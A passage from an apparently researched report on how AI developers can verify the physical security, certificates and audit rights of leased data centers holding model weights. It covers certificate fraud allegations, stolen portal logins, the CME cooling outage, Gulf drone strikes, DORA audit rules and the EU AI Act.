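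The SEC could also have compared the data center's rating with its own record of outages. NDTV's *Indian Origin Ex-CEO Pays $1.8 Million To Resolve Case Of False Claims* gives the Tier IV standard as 99.995% uptime, which allows about 26 minutes of downtime a year. One bad year wouldn't disprove a rating, because the percentage describes what to expect over a long period. But a three-hour power loss would use up almost seven years' allowance, which would justify sending an engineer to inspect the site. The length of the SEC's outages, if it had any, is not public.

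### The Delve allegations

Anyone who had looked for Uptime Council's other customers would probably have caught the SEC forgery. It is harder to catch a report that a real audit firm issued without doing the audit. An accusation of this kind surfaced in 2026 involving Delve, a startup whose software helps companies prepare for audits such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

Two students left MIT in 2023 to build Delve, which reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). On March 18, 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous writer with links to a former customer, published *Delve* (2026). It accused the company of faking evidence and of writing auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved them without proper checks. It also alleged that Delve's "US-based auditors" were Indian companies operating through US shell companies.

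The most specific claims rest on a leaked internal spreadsheet. According to Corporate Compliance Insights' summary of these claims, 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports that DeepDelver examined were nearly identical, including their grammatical errors, with only the customer's name and logo changed. Some drafts allegedly contained test procedures and conclusions before the customer had submitted any evidence.

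Delve denies this. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. In a video on April 3, the founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" and said the posts relied on fabricated claims and selected screenshots.

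The startup accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. One of Delve's founders described this as "parting ways", but Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, confirmed it had asked Delve to leave over a breakdown of trust. A reporter for Gazetteer SF contacted all 11 customers named in the original post. Only a handful answered, and none of them stood by the company. A false accusation can cause this loss of confidence as well as a true one. The Tech and IANS Research both treat the claims as unproven, and The Tech's April 9 article cites no finding by a court or regulator.

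Similar wording is weak evidence by itself, because auditors reuse text and companies that buy the same software often end up with similar controls. Templates are a much poorer explanation for a conclusion written before the evidence existed, since nobody can know the result of a test before doing it. If that part of the accusation is true, Delve's reply that the auditors are responsible only changes who is to blame, and a developer that relied on such a report would still have no evidence that anyone had tested a lock.

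The published allegations concern Delve's customers in general and don't single out data centers. But a small cloud provider or operator in a developer's hosting chain may have bought its report this way, perhaps without realizing anything was wrong.

### Three questions about one document

A developer that receives a certificate or audit report has to check separately whether the document is authentic, whether its author did the work it describes, and whether the building still matches the document.

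| Question | Cheapest test | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the document authentic? | Ask the issuer to confirm it, using contact details from a license list or public register | The issuer is real but did little or no work |
| Did the author do the work? | Ask when the auditor visited, and look for the visit in the building's own log | The visit was superficial, or the operator misled the auditor |
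| Does the building still match? | Pick one claim from the document and watch staff demonstrate it | Claims the developer did not pick, or a staged demonstration |

As a first test, the developer should email the issuer a copy of the document and ask whether it matches the original, because an operator could alter a genuine report by deleting an exception or adding a building. The reply might take a day.

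The second test works because a data center is supposed to record its visitors. Suppose the operator of Site C, the invented city building from the example above, has a SOC 2 report whose auditor describes inspecting the hall in November 2025. The developer can ask for that month's visitor log. If the auditor's name isn't in it, either the auditor never came or the log is incomplete, and a developer with model weights in the hall needs to know about either problem. If the auditor inspected the hall by video, the developer can ask for the date of the call and who held the camera.

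A developer can also choose one test from the report and ask to see the record the auditor examined, such as the approval for a particular badge. An operator that went through a real audit can usually find it within a day or two. If the report contains nothing specific to the building, such as its system names or door types, the developer should ask the auditor why. Audit firms also undergo peer review, and Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA's Peer Review Board has issued guidance to help reviewers identify risks in SOC 2 work. But peer review examines a firm's work in general and may never cover the report on a given building.

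An honest auditor can also be deceived. The Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) announced charges against a former manager at a Virginia company for allegedly obstructing federal audits and misleading agencies about the security of a cloud platform whose users included the US Army. The alleged scheme ran from about March 2020 until at least November 2021. If the charges are true, calling the auditors would not have exposed the scheme, because they were real and had done audit work.

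Only the third test checks the building as it is now. For physical security, the developer can open a door that should set off an alarm and time how long the guard takes to respond. For power, it can attend the operator's next generator test. Both require a contract that allows inspections. It helps if the developer chooses which claim to test on the day of the visit, because an operator that knows a week ahead which generator will be inspected can make sure that one works.

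Determined people can stage even a site visit. In a US case over servers diverted to China, prosecutors allege that the defendants used fabricated records, staged inspections and thousands of "dummy" servers to mislead company compliance staff and the authorities, according to Converge Digest. The defendants had a strong motive, since the systems diverted in the spring of 2025 alone were worth about $510 million. Counting the servers in a rack doesn't reveal which are dummies. An inspector is much more likely to find them by picking a few servers at random, reading their serial numbers and having them run a short program.

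AiNET's data center could in principle have deserved a Tier III rating even with a forged certificate, which is why the government made separate allegations about the letters and the building. But a successful generator test shouldn't reassure a developer that discovers a forgery, because the operator also keeps the door logs, the camera footage and the records of destroyed disks, and the developer can't check past entries by repeating the events they record. It would be safer to remove the model weights first and investigate afterwards.

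## Two incidents at leased data centers: stolen access accounts and a cooling failure

Leased data centers can fail their tenants even when their certificates are genuine. Thieves stole the logins that customers of the Asian operators GDS and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres used to arrange visits and repairs. Workers at a CyrusOne site near Chicago made a mistake with the cooling towers, and one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges stopped trading for more than ten hours.

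### The stolen logins

Bloomberg's *Hackers Scored Corporate Giants’ Logins for Data Centers* (2023) first reported, on February 21, that hackers had obtained email addresses and passwords for the customer-support websites of two data center operators, GDS in Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres (STT GDC) in Singapore. The hackers had logged into some of the accounts. The theft affected about 2,000 customers. STT GDC owns a minority stake in GDS but doesn't run it.

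Bloomberg's information came from a US cybersecurity company that had followed the thieves since 2021. Resecurity's *Cyber Attacks on Data Center Organizations* identifies the operators only by country, but the details match the two that Bloomberg named:

- September 2021: Resecurity warned both operators.
- January 2023: Resecurity found signs that someone had tried to get into the customer portals of ten organizations, some of them in India. Around January 24, after Resecurity contacted China's national computer emergency team, GDS made its customers change their passwords. STT GDC did the same at about that time.
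- January 28, 2023: The thief offered the data for sale on a forum popular with ransomware groups.
- February 20, 2023: Login details appeared on another forum, where an unknown number of people could download them.

About 16 months passed between the first warning and the forced password changes. Some customers told Resecurity that they had received a notice to change their passwords, while others had never heard of the theft.

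Most of the customers were financial institutions, investment funds, biomedical research companies, technology vendors, online retailers and cloud or internet providers. One was a US data center operator that rented space from one of the Asian companies. The thief had logins that the US operator's IT staff used for the foreign site, so a tenant of the US operator could have been exposed through a portal it had never heard of.

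Resecurity believes, with moderate confidence, that the thief took more than 2,000 records from GDS. The records included phone numbers and references to ID cards, which the operator probably used to verify customers. The thief also took over an internal email account for registering visitors and copied a list of security cameras with their video stream identifiers and fairly simple passwords. Data Center Dynamics puts the number of cameras at 30,000. Resecurity got the camera data from the thief and got no answer about it from the operators, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone watched the video.

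The thief took a customer database of about 1,210 records from STT GDC. The portals someone tried to enter in January 2023 had functions for "remote hands" work, access permissions, and moving equipment in and out.

STT GDC (2023) rejected much of Bloomberg's story on the day it appeared. The company said it had investigated in 2021, brought in outside experts and found no unauthorized access or data loss. It added that the stolen logins had not worked for some time. According to STT GDC, its portals are cloud applications that other companies host, and they have no connection to data center infrastructure or customers' machines. It said any threat to the portals has "no bearing whatsoever" on physical security.

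### Why a customer portal is part of the perimeter

Guards at a data center don't know most visitors, so they check each visitor's ID against a list of people whom customers have authorized. Customers add names through a portal or by email, so anyone who controls a customer's account can add one. A visitor added this way shows genuine ID that matches the list, and the guard follows the procedure correctly by opening the door. No alarm sounds, so under the timely-detection rule the guards have no time to respond.

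An attacker may not even need to visit the data center. A service request can send one of the operator's technicians to a rack, and a request to move equipment can get a box past the front desk.

STT GDC's reply is a good answer to the concern that someone could use the portal to hack into servers or switch off the power, but it doesn't address physical access. The company also says that customers use its portals to book deliveries. A delivery ends with someone opening a loading dock, so a request from a stolen account could let an intruder in unless the employee who reads it confirms it in some other way. STT GDC may require such confirmation, but its statement doesn't mention it. The statement also doesn't cover the cameras and the visitor mailbox, which belonged to the Chinese operator.

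The confirmation has to rely on something the thief doesn't have. If the operator calls the phone number in the customer's account, a thief who can edit the account can change the number and answer the call. A developer can instead give the operator a number on paper and require a call to it before any new visitor, repair or shipment. The developer can also require a hardware security key for each login and keep the number of accounts small.

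There is no public evidence that anyone used the stolen logins to enter a building or remove a machine.

STT GDC didn't cite a certificate or audit report in its defense. Even a clean SOC 2 Type II report on the buildings might have excluded the portals, since other companies host them. An auditor who sampled visitor records would also have seen nothing wrong with a visit a thief had booked, since the record would show the customer's approval.

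### The cooling failure at Aurora

CME Group runs markets for futures and other derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as oil or government bonds. Its main data center is in Aurora, Illinois, about 50 miles from Chicago. In 2016, CME sold the building to the data center operator CyrusOne and leased back space for 15 years. CME therefore came to depend on CyrusOne for cooling, which it had previously run itself.

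CyrusOne had in turn outsourced the running of roughly 50 North American data centers to Jones Lang LaSalle, a property services company, according to Carrier Management (2025). Some CyrusOne executives expected this to standardize procedures, while others feared worse service. Some potential tenants went elsewhere, partly because they wanted more of the operator's own staff on site. CyrusOne still oversees the work, and other operators have similar arrangements. The published accounts attribute the failure to "onsite staff and contractors" without specifying who employed them.

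Cooling towers carry heat away by evaporating water outdoors. In freezing weather the water can turn to ice and damage the towers, so staff prepare them for winter. The table shows what happened in November 2025.

| Time (Central) | Event |
|---|---|
| November 26 | Workers switch the towers to a cold-weather mode without following the procedure for draining them |
| November 27, 4:19 a.m. | CyrusOne first tells clients, including CME, about a problem |
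| November 27, 8:41 p.m. | CME emails its clients that its markets have halted |
| November 28 | CME reopens its markets after more than ten hours, though one trading platform stays offline for most of the day |

The first notice went out more than 16 hours before CME's email about the halt. The time of the notice comes from a confidential report on the causes of the failure, described in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025).

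Temperatures inside passed 100°F (38°C) despite the cold outside, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025). The building never lost power. Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* cites a CME statement that the first repair attempts made things worse and eventually caused several chillers, the refrigeration machines that cool the water, to fail. CyrusOne restarted some of them at limited capacity and brought in temporary equipment. *Chicago data centre outage forced clearers to turn away clients* reports that other firms with servers in the building also had to take systems offline.

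CyrusOne advertised backup cooling at the site. Spare units protect against faults that happen independently. Suppose each of two chillers is out of order on 1% of days. If the faults are unrelated, both are out on 1 day in 10,000. But if workers make the same mistake with both chillers once every 500 days, that mistake alone causes both to fail 20 times as often. A requirement like SF Compute's N+1 rule does little to protect against this kind of error.

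The building was also about two decades old and lacked automation for critical functions. Industry executives told Bloomberg that the failure showed the danger of operating without automatic temperature controls that can override human mistakes.

### The decision to stay

CME had a backup site in the New York area but didn't move to it, because the available information suggested the outage would be short. Switching sites wouldn't have been seamless and would have meant starting a complex recovery plan. During the night, CME kept telling clients to expect a fix in the "near term".

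Staying can seem sensible at every moment of an outage like this. If the repair is always an hour away and the move takes longer than an hour, waiting looks better each time someone asks. The way out is to set a deadline beforehand that doesn't depend on the repair estimate:

latest time to decide = time until the machines must be off − time needed to move

Suppose a hall is at 80°F and warming by 10°F an hour, and the machines must be off at 105°F. That leaves two and a half hours. If moving takes an hour and a half, someone has to give the order within the first hour unless the temperature has started to fall. A developer that only needs to save its work and shut the machines down in 15 minutes could wait for another hour and a quarter. (These figures are invented, and real halls with dense AI machines can heat up much faster.)

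CME had practiced the move 33 days earlier, on Saturday, October 25, in the annual disaster recovery test run by the FIA, the futures industry's trade association. CME Group's *2025 FIA Test Script* (2025) included one scenario in which CME lost all its Chicago-area data centers and another in which the production room in its primary data center failed. More than 100 organizations took part in the test, and FIA (2025) called it a success.

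The test probably showed that the backup systems worked and that customers could connect to them. But customers had practiced connecting on an earlier Saturday, and each entered five to ten test trades. CME also planned to complete the switch before the test began at 9 a.m., so nobody had to decide whether to move while an operator promised that the cooling would be back soon. The production-room scenario assumed that customers' own connections in the building still worked, but these might fail if the building overheated.

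### Repairs, changes and certificates

CyrusOne added more backup cooling within days, according to Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025). The company also revised its cold-weather procedures, put more engineers on site, increased staff training and began strengthening the plant in phases.

The next exercise, scheduled for October 24, 2026, was closer to what had happened. Its only scenario, according to CME Group's *2026 FIA Test Script* (2026), was that the Aurora data center is down. Firms that could connect only through Aurora couldn't take part, so they learned about this weakness before the next emergency. Some of CME's clearing systems, which settle trades, also now rotate between cloud regions. This is a better test than a yearly drill because each region regularly runs the live systems.

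Drills don't prevent every outage, however. CME's clearing arm runs monthly practice switches, according to CME Group's *CME Disaster Recovery Testing*, yet it recorded 8 hours and 31 minutes of outages in the last quarter of 2025. WatersTechnology's *CME’s Duffy addresses outages as exchanges push toward 24/7 trading* reports that figure and two more major CME outages in January and February 2026.

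CyrusOne had plenty of certificates. CyrusOne's *Certifications and Audits*, which predates the outage, lists these among others:

- ISO 27001 for its US data centers, with environmental safeguards and facility management in scope
- SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports, with both security and availability in the SOC 2 report
- PCI DSS
- FISMA, a US government security standard, at the "High" level
- a design that meets "TIA 942 Class 4" for electrical and mechanical systems, which is the company's own description and doesn't specify the buildings

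The SOC 2 reports also included results from tests of CyrusOne's recovery plans. For Aurora, an online directory has two entries titled *CyrusOne*. The entry for CHI1, the building where CyrusOne said the failure occurred, lists ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. The entry for the neighboring building, CHI2, lists no SOC 2 report and describes CHI2 as the home of CME's trading platform. A tenant that relied on the directory could easily have checked the wrong building.

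All these certificates could have been accurate. CyrusOne had a procedure for draining the towers, but workers didn't follow it on one day in November. An auditor who reviewed the previous winter's changeover might have found no problems.

### Which check could have shown the weakness

| Check | Stolen logins | Cooling failure |
|---|---|---|
| Audit report | Only if it covered the portal and how staff confirm requests | Could confirm that a procedure existed |
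| Announced visit | Unlikely, because the visitor list would look normal | Could show the old plant and missing automatic controls |
| Unannounced test | Yes, by seeing whether anyone questions an unusual request | Limited, because a surprise test of live cooling is dangerous |
| Live data | Yes, if the customer sees every login and request | Yes, if someone acts on rising temperatures |
| Joint drill | Could show how long it takes to cancel stolen accounts | Could show whether people decide to move in time |

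An unannounced test of the portal is cheap and gives the clearest answer. A developer gets written permission from a senior manager at the operator, who tells nobody at the site. The developer then uses one of its own accounts to register a visitor the guards have never met, at an odd hour, and waits to see whether anyone calls to confirm. The visitor carries the permission letter and leaves after reaching the hall door. As with audit samples, a single success proves little. Even if all ten of ten tests led to a callback, this would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than about 26%.

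Between tests, live copies of each portal login, visitor registration and repair request would help the developer's security team spot any that none of its colleagues made. The portal should send these copies automatically and not through the account itself, where a thief could turn them off.

Temperature data are even easier to get. Servers normally have temperature sensors, so a tenant that owns its machines can read them without the operator's permission. But by the time the air at a server warms up, the cooling system may have been malfunctioning for a while. A tenant should also ask for the chilled water temperature, the status of the pumps and chillers, and the operator's notices. It isn't public how much of this information CME could see. But CME did have a notice from 4:19 a.m., so the harder problem at Aurora was deciding how to respond.

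An announced visit by a cooling engineer might have been the best way to prevent the failure. The seasonal changeover is predictable, so a tenant can ask for a week's notice and have its engineer watch the work or review the checklist afterward. The engineer can also ask which steps are automatic if nobody responds to a high temperature. Few tenants have the staff to do this at every site, and an operator may not want a customer watching its workers, but one day a year is a modest request for a building that holds an entire training run.

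A joint drill should include the operator and the people who would make the decisions in a real incident. For the cooling failure, someone from the operator can give a reassuring repair estimate while the simulated temperature keeps rising, to test whether the developer's staff stick to their deadline. For the stolen logins, the two companies can pretend that a customer account was compromised an hour ago, then time how long it takes to block the account, cancel the visits booked through it and call back any technician already on the way. CME Group's *Operational Resilience* now describes recovery tests with key vendors, but doesn't mention whether CyrusOne has rehearsed a cooling failure with CME.

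Door security also needs attention during a cooling emergency. CyrusOne brought extra personnel and equipment to Aurora, as any operator would. Temporary cooling may require open doors and hoses through corridors, and unvetted contractors may arrive. A developer can agree beforehand on who will escort these people near its machines, and include escorting in the drill.

### What an outage would cost a training run

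An exchange can't recover the trading it missed overnight, but a training run can resume from its last saved copy. The time it loses has three parts:

lost time = work since the last save + time the cluster is down + time to restart

The table uses a hypothetical cluster of 16,000 chips that costs $2 per chip per hour, or $32,000 an hour in total. Restarting it and checking for heat damage takes two hours. The table assumes the worst case, in which the machines stop just before the next save.

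| | Saves every 30 minutes | Saves every 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Work since the last save | 0.5 hours | 6 hours |
| Cluster down | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Restart | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Total | 12.5 hours ($400,000) | 18 hours ($576,000) |
| Total if the cluster is down for 72 hours | 74.5 hours ($2.38 million) | 80 hours ($2.56 million) |

Saving more often cuts the loss by 5.5 hours at most, however long the outage lasts. In a three-day outage, that reduction hardly matters, and the developer mostly needs the operator to restore the cooling quickly. With several hours' warning, as at Aurora, the developer could also save everything and stop the run cleanly, which would reduce the loss of unsaved work to almost nothing.

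Saving loses time if it interrupts the work. A standard approximation for the best interval between saves is the square root of 2 × the time one save takes × the average time between failures. If a save takes 1 minute and ordinary faults stop this cluster every 10 hours (600 minutes), the best interval is about 35 minutes. Broken chips and network faults are much more common than building failures, so a developer of large models will probably save often enough anyway.

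The example leaves out the cost of a delayed product, which could be larger than the cost of the chips. It also assumes that the saved copies survive, so at least one should be in another building. That building needs the same protection as the first, because a saved copy contains the model weights. A developer that guards against a cooling failure by keeping copies at a less secure site makes theft easier. Models already serving customers are closer to CME's situation, because users notice an outage within seconds, though a developer that runs the models in several places can shift the traffic.

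### The strikes in the Gulf and the choice of site

Auditing a building's controls cannot prevent all damage, because some can occur even when the guards, badge readers and spare chillers are in order. In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, drones damaged three Amazon data centers. Amazon first said "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at a site in the United Arab Emirates, but on March 2 it confirmed drone strikes, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Drones "directly struck" two sites in the Emirates, according to Fortune (2026), and another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that the strikes damaged the structures and cut power, and that Amazon expected a long recovery. Later that month, drone activity disrupted Amazon's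 Bahrain service again. The Nation's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites a Reuters report that the Emirates strike was the first known military disruption of a data center run by a major US technology company.

A siting review covers the hazards around a building, such as floodplains, earthquake zones, flight paths, chemical plants, military targets and dependence on a single power line. It can lead a developer to reject a site or use it only for less valuable work, and it can also show that a main site and its backup share a hazard. Keeping copies in two buildings a few miles apart can protect against a fire, but the Gulf strikes damaged sites in two countries within days, so a customer there needed a copy outside the region. Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reported that Amazon told AFP in late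 March it was helping customers move to its servers elsewhere in the world.

A review can't reliably predict whether war will break out during a 15-year lease. A developer at the end of a hosting chain can't change a poorly chosen location, but it can decide whether to use the site and what to keep there. It can also agree on events that trigger a move, such as a government warning to leave the country, and reserve computing power elsewhere while some is still available. If the staff have to evacuate, the disks may be left unguarded in a damaged building, which is another reason to keep the encryption keys elsewhere.

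## European audit rights: what banks can demand and what AI developers must ensure

A developer needs the data center operator's consent to watch a cooling changeover or time a guard's response, and most tenants have to negotiate for it. Banks in the European Union have a stronger position because EU law requires their contracts for important technology services to give them access to the provider's premises. The EU also requires developers of the most capable AI models to protect the infrastructure those models run on, but it doesn't give them a similar right of access.

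### What a bank's contract has to contain

Since January 17, 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, stock exchanges and most other financial firms in the EU. It is meant to keep them running when their technology fails or someone attacks it. A bank stays responsible for a service it rents, so much of the law concerns suppliers such as cloud providers.

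Article 28 (official text on EUR-Lex) covers the whole relationship between a bank and its supplier. The bank must investigate the supplier before signing. It must also decide in advance how often to audit the supplier and what to examine, based on the risk, and verify that its auditors have the right skills for complex services. The bank must be able to end the contract if the supplier shows weaknesses in how it manages technology risk. This right is broader than CoreWeave's right to leave Applied Digital's building, where the landlord first gets time to repair a breach.

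Article 30 requires every technology contract to state where the supplier will provide the service and store the data, and the supplier must give notice before changing either location. But the contract only has to name the region or country, so a bank can comply without knowing the building's address.

The stronger terms apply when the service supports a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances or its ability to operate. The contract must then include:

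- "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" for the bank, anyone it appoints and its supervisor
- the right to copy relevant documents on site if they are critical to the supplier's operations
- the supplier's full cooperation during on-site inspections
- details of the scope, procedures and frequency of inspections

The supplier may not use its other contracts or its own policies, such as a ban on visitors, to impede these rights. But if an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the bank and the supplier can agree on "alternative assurance levels". At Site C, the invented building where five tenants share a hall, a bank might accept an escorted walk past its own racks and a written report on the rest. Article 30 doesn't specify how much weaker the alternative may be.

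Very small financial firms can agree to have an independent third party do the inspections. The supplier appoints that third party, just as an operator hires its own SOC 2 auditor.

One questioner told EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, that the "unrestricted" wording was "very troublesome" and seemed to contradict a national law on communications services. A supplier that carries other people's messages may be legally required to keep outsiders away from some of its equipment.

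Article 29 of DORA also requires a bank to assess whether a long chain of subcontractors would limit its ability to monitor the service. A separate EU regulation from 2025 requires the contract to secure access and audit rights against subcontractors that support critical functions. This requirement works like the flow-down clause in CoreWeave's contract with Meta and has a similar gap. An operator that provides space, power and cooling for the bank's machines probably counts as a technology subcontractor, but the landlord's guard firm probably doesn't, so the audit rights may not cover it.

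### When a certificate is enough

A bank with hundreds of suppliers can't visit them all. The European Commission set out the permitted audit methods in Delegated Regulation 2024/1773, which contains detailed rules under DORA. According to Springlex's *Article 8 Contractual clauses*, a bank uses its own auditors or ones it appoints and, where appropriate, audits shared with other customers.

The same article allows certificates and the supplier's own audit reports where appropriate, but a bank may not rely on them alone over time. It can use them only on certain conditions, which include these:

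- The certificate or report covers the systems and key controls that the bank has identified.
- The bank studies the content and checks that it isn't out of date.
- The bank is satisfied that the assessor is competent.
- The assessor tested whether the key controls work in practice.
- The bank can ask for changes to the scope of later reports.
- The bank keeps the right to carry out its own audits.

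The paperwork for Site C would fail some of these conditions, because the report on the doors covers a period that ended before the customer's data arrived, and no report covers the guards. Each bank decides which controls are key, so a bank that had listed guard response as a key control could not accept these documents, but one that had never considered guards could perhaps accept them once the operator's next report arrived.

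The rule also sets no deadline. "Over time" could mean two years or five, and a bank with several low-risk suppliers has reason to prefer five. Still, the rule would have helped the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which paid for a building for years while relying on letters the operator had supplied. Under the rule, a bank in that position would have had to ask who the assessor was and what the assessor had tested.

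Before DORA, banks relied on guidelines that the European Banking Authority (EBA) issued in 2019. According to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026), the EBA replaced them in September 2026 with guidelines that cover services other than technology. Contracts for cloud computing and data centers now fall mainly under DORA.

### How banks audit a cloud provider together

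A bank with five auditors can do little with a right to audit Amazon. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, started the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG) in 2017 so that financial firms could use their audit rights together. In *Agile with compliance*, a talk about the exchange's move to the cloud, Tuffers recalls that regulators would accept US cloud providers only if the exchange could audit them without restriction and actually did so. When the exchange first asked one of these providers for a full audit, the idea was "not compatible with their culture". The workshops that followed led to the creation of the CCAG.

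Two Deutsche Börse managers explained the saving with simple numbers. Girg and Bahnemann (2018), in *Collaborative Cloud Audit Group*, suppose that one customer's audit takes 100 units of effort, of which 80 go on questions that every customer would ask. Two separate audits cost the provider 200 units. If the customers share the common part, the cost falls to 120:

provider's effort = 80 + 20 × number of customers

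For 50 customers, the same formula gives 1,080 units instead of 5,000. These numbers are illustrative and exclude the work of getting 50 banks to agree.

Girg and Bahnemann describe the procedure as it stood in 2018:

1. The members choose a provider. The choice depends on how many of them want the audit, how many auditors they can spare, and whether the provider is ready and has already granted audit rights.
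2. Each firm that joins must be a customer of the provider and have its own unrestricted audit rights. It names at least one auditor and one legal contact.
3. The provider waives its confidentiality agreements so that the participants can share what they learn.
4. The group ranks the risks, decides what to examine, and sends the provider the scope, the timetable, the list of participants and a first request for documents.
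5. The auditors do the fieldwork, partly remotely and partly through inspections of data centers and operations centers.
6. The provider checks the observations for factual errors before the group completes its report.
7. Each firm decides what the findings mean for its own business, and the firms follow up with the provider separately or together.

Members of the group send their own auditors and pay their own travel costs, rather than hiring an accounting firm to do the audit for everyone. The auditors can bring in outside help. This avoids the main conflict of interest in SOC 2 reports, because the company under examination neither chooses nor pays the auditors. However, the depth of an audit depends on how many people the members can spare that year.

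The group planned data center inspections from the start, but later accounts don't show that they became routine.

| Audit | Size of the group | Duration | Where the auditors worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2018 (as planned) | Not stated | February to July | Remotely and on site, including data centers |
| Google, 2020 | 39 members | About six months | Remotely |
| Amazon, 2022 | More than 50 members | February to December | Remotely and in Seattle, Dublin and Frankfurt |
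| Amazon, 2023 | More than 50 members | Not stated | Remotely and at Amazon's offices in Arlington, Virginia |
| Amazon, 2024 | Not stated | February to December | On site at two locations in Europe and North America |

The 2020 audit took place during the pandemic, so Google replaced the usual meetings and inspections with shared files and video calls, according to *Earning customer trust through a pandemic* (Urbas, 2021). An auditor from Commerzbank, one of the participants, said the group had verified documents, reviewed samples and interviewed experts. These methods suit software, but auditors cannot physically test a door over a video call.

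Amazon's cloud business, AWS, doesn't say whether any of the later site work took place inside a data center. AWS says the 2022 auditors examined whether its infrastructure was "highly available and resilient", which may have included power and cooling. Its examples of topics for 2023 are access management, change control, logging and encryption. Its 2024 examples add the management of suppliers and staff, but don't include guards, visitor logs or generators. The auditors may still have covered the buildings without AWS mentioning it, because they select topics from the Cloud Controls Matrix, an industry catalog with a section on data center security.

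German insurers run a similar audit through their trade association, GDV. They carried out their second audit of AWS by videoconference and through a secure document portal, according to AWS News Feed's *AWS completes the second GDV community audit with participant insurers in Germany* (2026).

Only the participants and their regulators receive the results of either group's audits, so an AI developer that rents from AWS can't read what 50 banks found about its supplier. It can't join the CCAG either, because the group admits only regulated financial institutions.

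Tuffers, whose team at Deutsche Börse manages the exchange's use of the cloud, says he inherits all the audit findings and has to chase the providers until they fix them.

### The case for keeping auditors out

Cloud providers have reasonable objections to unlimited inspection. Inspections bring strangers near other customers' machines, and audits of shared records can reveal who those customers are. A detailed report on which doors have faulty alarms would also be useful to a burglar, and dozens of banks would have copies. This is a good reason to keep the results secret, even though secrecy prevents outsiders from judging how thorough the audits are.

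Repeated requests for evidence are also a burden. FINOS's *Common Cloud Controls* (2026), a post from an open-source group for the financial industry, says different teams keep asking cloud providers' customers and risk staff for evidence on identical controls, each time in a new format. It says the result is "delay, cost, and fatigue" with no meaningful gain in safety.

Shared audits address the complaint about burden better than the one about confidentiality. They also make any omission common to every bank involved. If 50 banks do one audit together and leave out the guards, none of them will have tested the guards, whereas some might have thought to do so if each bank had done its own small audit.

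The confidentiality objection is strong in a shared hall like the one at Site C, and much weaker when a developer rents a whole building, because there are no other customers to protect. An operator could still object that visitors would learn how its security works, but it can limit what they copy and take away.

### Inspectors for the largest suppliers

Some suppliers matter to so many banks that the EU also supervises them directly. Three EU authorities share the work: the EBA for banking, EIOPA for insurance and pensions, and ESMA for financial markets. They designate a supplier as critical if its failure would disrupt the financial system and customers couldn't easily replace it. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the authorities collected banks' registers of contracts, assessed the suppliers and heard their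 objections before announcing the decisions on November 18, 2025.

The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) contains 19 companies, including European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* classes two others on the list, Equinix (EMEA) and Digital Realty's InterXion, as data center and colocation businesses. The list doesn't include CoreWeave or any company that mainly develops AI models.

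One of the authorities acts as "Lead Overseer" for each critical supplier. Its assessment must cover physical security, including that of data centers. Its inspectors can enter the supplier's business premises and seal rooms or records during an inspection. They normally give reasonable notice, but they can skip it if a warning would make the inspection pointless. A developer would have to negotiate hard for the right to inspect without notice, which is the most important power for finding out how guards behave on an ordinary night.

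A supplier that refuses an inspection or withholds information faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue, for at most six months. For a company with revenue of $100 billion a year, the maximum is about $2.7 million a day, or roughly $500 million over six months.

The overseer can only recommend repairs, so the penalty doesn't apply to a supplier that lets inspectors in but doesn't follow their recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it won't follow it, and the overseer can publicly name a supplier that gives no adequate explanation. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using the service. This would hurt the supplier badly, but it would also hurt the banks, so the authorities have to give the banks time to switch.

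The overseer's powers are weaker outside the EU, where its inspectors can enter a building only if the supplier consents and the country's authorities don't object. Inspectors could therefore be kept out of an American data center that serves European banks. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over the cloud providers.

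It isn't known whether EU inspectors entered any data center in 2026. In November 2025, ESMA described examinations only as "upcoming". DORA requires the authorities to publish penalties and certain refusals to cooperate, with some exceptions, but it doesn't require them to publish ordinary inspection reports. An inspection of an Equinix hall would therefore not normally be made public if it found no problems, or if it found a broken lock that Equinix then replaced.

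### The AI Act and the developer's duty

The EU AI Act covers the same data centers through obligations on AI developers. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

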